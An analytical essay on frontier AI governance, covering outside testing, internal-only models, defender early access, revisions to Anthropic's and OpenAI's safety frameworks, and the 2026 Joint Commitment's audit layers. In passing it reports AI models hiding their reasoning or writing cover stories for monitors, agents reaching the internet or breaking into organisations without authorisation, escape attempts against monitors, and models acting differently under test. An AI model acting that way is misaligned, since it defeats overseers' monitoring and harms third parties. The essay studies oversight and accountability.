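Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access shows how work with an outside partner can weaken security even without an attacker. OpenAI seems to have recognised this kind of danger. When it warned about Astra in August, it planned tests by government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", and promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls for the riskier work. A recommendation may not be enough for a small organisation with no security staff. Making the controls a condition of access would be a stronger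 safeguard but might exclude some of the best testers.

A company can avoid some of these problems by having testers work on its own machines. This keeps the model behind the company's defences, but it also lets the company decide what the testers can access. Anthropic gave METR only summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff, OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigators to one week of activity, and Anthropic could have vetoed one review of its August Risk Report.

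Of the three limits, only the veto has much to do with preventing leaks, and a narrower right to remove dangerous details would have been enough for that. The other two mainly reduced what the reviewers could learn. Security is a good reason to control where testers work and what they can take away, but it doesn't justify hiding evidence from a reviewer whom the company already trusts with more sensitive material.

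Outside testing is also hard to compare between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its varied work with external testers, but variety doesn't show how deeply each tester could examine the models. Meta promises that its reports will describe the access it gave internal and external evaluators, along with the time and resources spent. That would help readers distinguish a week of prompting from three months with an unrestricted model.

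### Keeping a model inside the company

The simplest way for a developer to reduce misuse by outsiders is never to release the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies were debating whether to do this with future frontier models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

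Anonymous sources can't establish how many employees hold these views, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the account. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work.

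Anthropic is right about this, because keeping a model internal deals with only some of the dangers. In its framework, Meta expects catastrophes involving weapons or cyberattacks to come mostly from people who misuse a model they can access, so narrower access should make these less likely. But it thinks loss of control may be about equally likely whether a model is public or used only by staff. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this view.

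A company could also restrict its own staff's use of the model, but that soon interferes with their work. Meta writes that the security needed for a model at the Critical level would be "functionally incompatible" with active development, since developers need broad access to the model they are building. OpenAI accepted some disruption in August, when it paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter controls.

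Internal use therefore depends heavily on monitoring. OpenAI's monitors for Astra, for example, rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people watching. If so, a company might keep a model internal because it is hard to control, and then rely on monitoring that works worst on that model.

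When a model is kept internal, the public also loses most of its ability to check the company's claims about it. Nobody outside the company can try to jailbreak the model or compare its behaviour with the company's description. The duty to report on internal models is also much weaker than the practice of publishing a system card at release. Meta promises to assess catastrophic risk from internal use regularly, but it gives summaries to the relevant authorities only "as appropriate".

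A company may give up little by keeping a model to itself. It can use the model to write software, make discoveries and build the next model, while competitors and critics have to work with weaker ones. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Choosing profit would usually mean releasing a model too early, but a company could also profit from using a dangerous model internally for a year.

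As a compromise, developers could release what a model produces but keep the model itself internal. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can check such a proof without using the model. Mills reports that some people foresee companies sharing their strongest systems only through products for science, mathematics and business. This compromise would work best where outsiders can verify the results. A customer who receives a million lines of code from a secret model can't easily tell whether it contains a deliberate flaw.

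### Giving defenders a head start

A model's cyber ability is the most plausible reason to give some outsiders access before others. A model that finds unknown flaws can help a software maker fix them or help a criminal exploit them. OpenAI wrote in its August warning that such models should help defenders deal with flaws before attackers find them. It also wanted the models deployed "responsibly and broadly". Those two aims conflict, because each new group of users makes it more likely that an attacker is among them.

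In the same warning, OpenAI described its controls on internal use and its plans for outside testing, but it didn't say how it would choose defenders, what they would have to prove about themselves, or how long their head start would last. These omissions matter because, under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may justify a release by arguing that the people with access wouldn't misuse the model, and the strength of that argument depends on how well OpenAI screens them.

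Screening users is hard because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A security consultant and a thief might both ask a model to find a way into a server, but only the consultant has the owner's permission. A company can check someone's identity and employer, but a criminal may get hold of an honest employee's login, so the company also has to monitor how people use the model.

Meta is more specific about who might get access first. When a model's cyber abilities reach Meta's threshold, the company commits to studying whether they would help attackers or defenders more, given each side's money, skill and motives. It will also consider special access for major software providers, widely used open-source projects and security services. It then repeats its tests with protections such as identity checks, strict limits on use, and logs. Because Meta commits only to "consider" special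 access, it could decide against it and still follow the framework.

A head start for defenders may achieve less than it seems to, because finding flaws is often faster than fixing them. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software. In a four-week head start, defenders find 700 of them, but the software's makers can repair only 50 a week, or 200 in total.

- The makers repair 200 flaws (4 × 50), so 800 remain when the public gets the model.
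- Defenders know about 500 of those 800 (700 − 200), and anyone who stole their list would have 500 ways to attack.

Inviting twice as many defenders to search for flaws would lengthen the list of flaws awaiting repair without making the software safer. A longer head start, or more engineers to write repairs, would help more. Early access is therefore most useful for products such as web browsers, whose makers can send a repair to most users within days, and less useful for hospital equipment that nobody has updated in years.

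NVIDIA wants to strengthen defenders by giving them open models. Its Open Secure AI Alliance includes CrowdStrike, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. According to Semafor, NVIDIA argues that policymakers should treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and that blanket restrictions would weaken defence and concentrate power. A bank could run such a model on its own computers and adapt it to its systems without sending details of its security weaknesses to an AI company.

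Futurum Group's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* contrasts NVIDIA's case for open models with the closed developers' argument that nobody can recall a published model once misuse is discovered. NVIDIA's proposal includes strong safeguards and "rapid remediation", but a quick fix protects people only if attackers can't keep using the old version. With open weights they can, and they also get the model on the same day as defenders. There is a good case for opening a model if attackers already have something equally capable. If the model is well ahead of the others, a limited release at least gives software makers some time to fix their products.

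## Who can change a commitment, and who checks that it was kept?

Developers write their own frameworks, so they can change them. Suppose a company promises to pause training if a model becomes able to carry out a cyberattack on its own. In March, the company's tests suggest that its next model will have this ability by June. In April, the company changes the promise into a recommendation for the whole industry. When the model gains the ability in June, the company continues training without breaking its policy, because the policy no longer commits it to pause.

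In their largest revisions, Anthropic and OpenAI each removed a rule that could have delayed a later model, though neither revision was as blatant as this.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

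| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from Anthropic's own models | Keep it below acceptable levels | Analyse it in public Risk Reports and explain whether the benefits justify it |
| Safeguards that aren't ready in time | Use equally strong temporary measures, or withdraw the model | No general promise to pause |
| A model that can replace an entry-level researcher | Make the case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | Threshold removed |
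| Plans for better protection | Stronger standards to be defined later | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |
| Staff reports that Anthropic broke the policy | Periodically publish information about them | Update the board every quarter, with public notice optional in serious cases |

GovAI explains that version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy started from strong protections, which the company could lower if competitors fell short. Version 3.0 instead starts from weaker protections, and Anthropic promises stronger ones only if its competitors do the same or it has a clear lead.

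Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was the race between developers. According to GovAI, a second reason was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model was dangerous. Crossing a threshold could require very expensive security or even a pause, so staff had a reason to conclude that a model was still just below the threshold.

On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, in the rewrite, it abolished that threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could double the pace of AI progress.

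Anthropic avoided less work than the timing suggests, because on February 10 it had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. That report dealt with much the same danger as the case Anthropic would have had to make if the model had crossed the threshold, though Anthropic did avoid having to show that the risk was acceptable.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Some critics complained that Anthropic had made its commitment to pause seem more binding than it was. GovAI agrees that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the biggest change in version 3.0 was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

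Anthropic's defenders can point to a footnote in version 2.2 of the policy. It said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The original 2023 policy had a much narrower exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely.

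The footnote shows that the promise was always conditional, but it doesn't fully justify the rewrite. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". It changed the policy in advance to prepare for that situation, and its rules on amendments also allowed this.

Strictly speaking, Anthropic therefore changed its promise rather than breaking it. That distinction matters little to anyone who relied on the promise, such as an employee who joined the company because of it. Anthropic had told the public that it would hold back under certain conditions, then removed the conditions before anyone could see whether it would do so.

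GovAI's defence of the rewrite compares three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which the company thought would leave it unable to do safety research on leading models. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. GovAI prefers the third because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

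The argument for honesty is persuasive, but the objection to the second option also applies to the third. Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its marginal risk is low, so it has a reason to underestimate that risk.

GovAI first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the public goals. It still thinks Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on what competitors do, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of capability. GovAI also worries that other companies will cite version 3.0 to justify weakening their own promises without publishing more in return.

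### Changing a rule after missing it

Smaller revisions can also bring a rule closer to what the company already does. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four cases in which it had not followed the policy's requirements to the letter.

| What happened | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
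| It replaced the tests of autonomy named in the policy without updating the policy | Clarified the policy |
| Some tests left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities | Began to track such gaps |
| Tests in one area weren't designed to establish the required safety margin | Stopped requiring a specific margin |

Anthropic judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. Its reasons for the changes were sensible. The three-month deadline had led staff to run frequent tests when they could have been improving them, and nobody could yet predict the safety margin with confidence. But two of the four changes made the rule easier to meet. A company that misses a deadline by three days and then doubles the time allowed will improve its compliance record even if it works no faster.

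In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It correctly said that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels, but the old commitment had forced the company to decide what to look for before it had a model it wanted to release.

### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk. The company changed three of them in version 2.

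| Danger | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, in the same category as biological and chemical | Research Category |
| Models acting on their own | Tracked as "model autonomy" | Split between a Tracked Category for self-improvement and several Research Categories |
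| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |

No test result in a Research Category can trigger OpenAI's rules for High or Critical models. OpenAI removed persuasion from its categories entirely, and said it would instead address it through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

Those measures could catch a campaign that uses ChatGPT to write thousands of false messages. They are less suited to an unusually persuasive model, because OpenAI no longer sets a level of persuasiveness at which it must strengthen safeguards before release.

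It would be harder to accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise here, because it published the new categories with the criteria it had used to choose them, and it had labelled the 2023 document a beta version. But the change shows that a developer can narrow a commitment by changing a definition. OpenAI redefined severe harm in a way that left persuasion out, so it didn't have to show that persuasion had become less dangerous.

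A company can also leave a definition unchanged for too long. OpenAI set no binding deadline for the further rewrite it announced after the break-in at Hugging Face, and the 2025 text was still in force in early December.

### Who makes the decisions

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's consent isn't required, but it can influence the outcome through its power over who sits on the board. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic promised to publish the new text before any change took effect. Under the current version, it may publish the new text on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

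The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the rules, interprets unclear ones, approves decisions on developing and releasing models, and is one of the people who receive complaints that somebody broke the rules. A stricter system would separate these roles. One person who knows the policy thoroughly can apply it consistently, but if that person misreads a rule, the same misreading could affect both the release decision and the response to any complaint about that decision.

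Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead if they decided that the safeguards for a dangerous model were adequate. Now they approve a Risk Report first and then "promptly" share it with both bodies. But since April 2026, Anthropic has also had to brief the trust regularly on training, tests and safeguards, which could give the trustees an earlier warning.

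OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly, because its Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations to leadership. But leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without waiting for their advice. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. So at both companies, executives with a commercial interest in a release make the first decision, and directors can correct a mistake only if they notice it.

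Employees may be among the first to notice a broken commitment. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and they can choose a recipient who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate each report, protect whoever made it from retaliation, and tell the board about it even if it proves unfounded. In March 2026 it published an expanded procedure that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

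Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism of the company) to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. This protection is valuable because it applies whether or not managers agree that the concern is serious.

Even a good reporting system depends on somebody acting on the reports. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the report is right, staff saw the problem but couldn't make the company act on it.

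### An audit of procedure

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Anthropic specifies that the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

| Question | Would a review of procedure cover it? |
|---|---|
| Did Anthropic publish a Risk Report within six months of the last one? | Yes |
| Did at least 200 employees receive the full version? | Yes |
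| Did the board receive its quarterly updates on staff complaints? | Yes |
| Was Anthropic right that the risk was low? | No |
| Would the safeguards stop a determined attacker? | No |

Procedure is worth checking because companies often neglect it when they are in a hurry, and a reviewer does not need to be an expert on biological weapons to check it. But Anthropic could have passed a procedural review while about 50,000 contractors had access to models without its biological weapons classifiers. Its staff believed the classifiers were in place, so they could have written the right reports and sent them to the right people on time.

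The outside reviews of Risk Reports come closer to judging outcomes, because the reviewers say whether they agree with Anthropic about the risk. Another weakness of the yearly review is that Anthropic doesn't promise to publish its results. Version 2.2 included the same kind of review, and Anthropic noted then that nobody had done one for such a policy before. Anthropic could publish a short list of the procedures the reviewer checked, and any that Anthropic had failed to follow, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

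### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary pact that deals mainly with who checks a developer's work. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the pact isn't limited to systems more capable than people.

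*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up. The accord is two pages long, including one page for signatures.

| Layer | What the company should have | What an auditor would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and measures to stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways | Which results should make the company stop? |
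| Internal oversight | A team that checks whether the controls work as intended and whether staff fix the problems found | How quickly must they fix a problem? |
| Outside audit | An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | What may the auditor see, and who chooses it? |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that problems get fixed | What happens if the committee and the chief executive disagree? |

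The Joint Commitment requires more than Anthropic's yearly review in one respect. Auditors must establish whether a control works, not only whether staff filled in the right forms. The commitment also covers training, which is when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission.

It is less clear which models the pact covers. If NVIDIA still held its 2025 view that it had no frontier models under development, it could argue that the four layers didn't yet apply to any of its models.

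### What does "as intended" mean?

The phrase "as intended" is central to the pact, but reports differ on what the outside auditor should apply it to. In Mascellino's account, the auditor assesses the company's controls, which might mean testing whether a monitor raises an alarm when an agent tries to escape. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that auditors will assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. That would require judging the agent's own behaviour, which is much harder because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

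Even the easier audit depends on what the company intended. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch 60% of escape attempts, and agents make 200 attempts in a year.

- The monitor catches 120 attempts (200 × 60%), exactly as intended.
- It misses the other 80, and the company still passes the audit.

Unless somebody sets a minimum, an audit against a company's own targets is easier to pass for a company that sets lower targets. A company that aimed for its monitor to catch 99% of attempts and achieved 97% would fail, although the monitor would miss only 6 of 200 attempts.

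The promise about hacking has a similar problem. Developers often intend their models to hack something, because that is how they test cyber ability. When Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, they were attempting the kind of task Anthropic had given them, but on real targets. Anthropic plainly didn't intend that, so this case is easy to classify. A case would be harder to classify if a company told an agent to find flaws "in related systems" and the agent attacked a supplier. The company could prevent disputes about what it intended by giving the auditor, before each test, a list of the systems its agents may enter.

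### Who would enforce the pact?

The pact creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Outsiders have already done useful work examining AI models, even though the models' great complexity makes this hard, as Trump said when he argued for self-policing. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence about automated research, and the UK's AI Security Institute measured how well the Astra models could attack a network. Both needed access that only the companies could give them, which is a reason to require it.

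Duball reports that Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono (2026) is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He calls the pact a positive step in many ways and sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

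The signatories don't treat the pact as final. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start", and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, the pact's main effect may be that a journalist or shareholder can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor and the members of its board committee. If a company can't answer a year after signing, that will be fairly good evidence that it hasn't kept its word.

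### Plans for common standards

An auditor needs a standard that the audited company didn't write. Anthropic wants third parties to judge developers' safety arguments eventually, and suggests that standards organisations and auditors could do so sooner through voluntary arrangements. The signatories of the Joint Commitment agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but this means that the companies the auditors will examine would write the standards.

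The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a separate body, is still only a plan. To be more than another adviser, it would need to set minimum results that companies could not change on their own, such as how many escape attempts a monitor must catch.

Trump said in September that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, though he named no members. The members' independence would be important. The Straits Times reports that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million.

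In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reported on December 4, 2026 that companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI had agreed to the newest pledge, Britain's Dumfries House Principles. Negotiations had begun two months earlier, after King Charles III invited the participants to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on UK-US relations, drafted the text.

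The ten principles call for "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI. Most companies would say they already take this approach, so an auditor would have little to check in that phrase alone. The 2023 White House pledge also began with broad principles, and the companies made more specific promises later, in frameworks they wrote themselves. The Dumfries House signatories could make their principles testable in the same way, but each company would again be able to revise its own framework.
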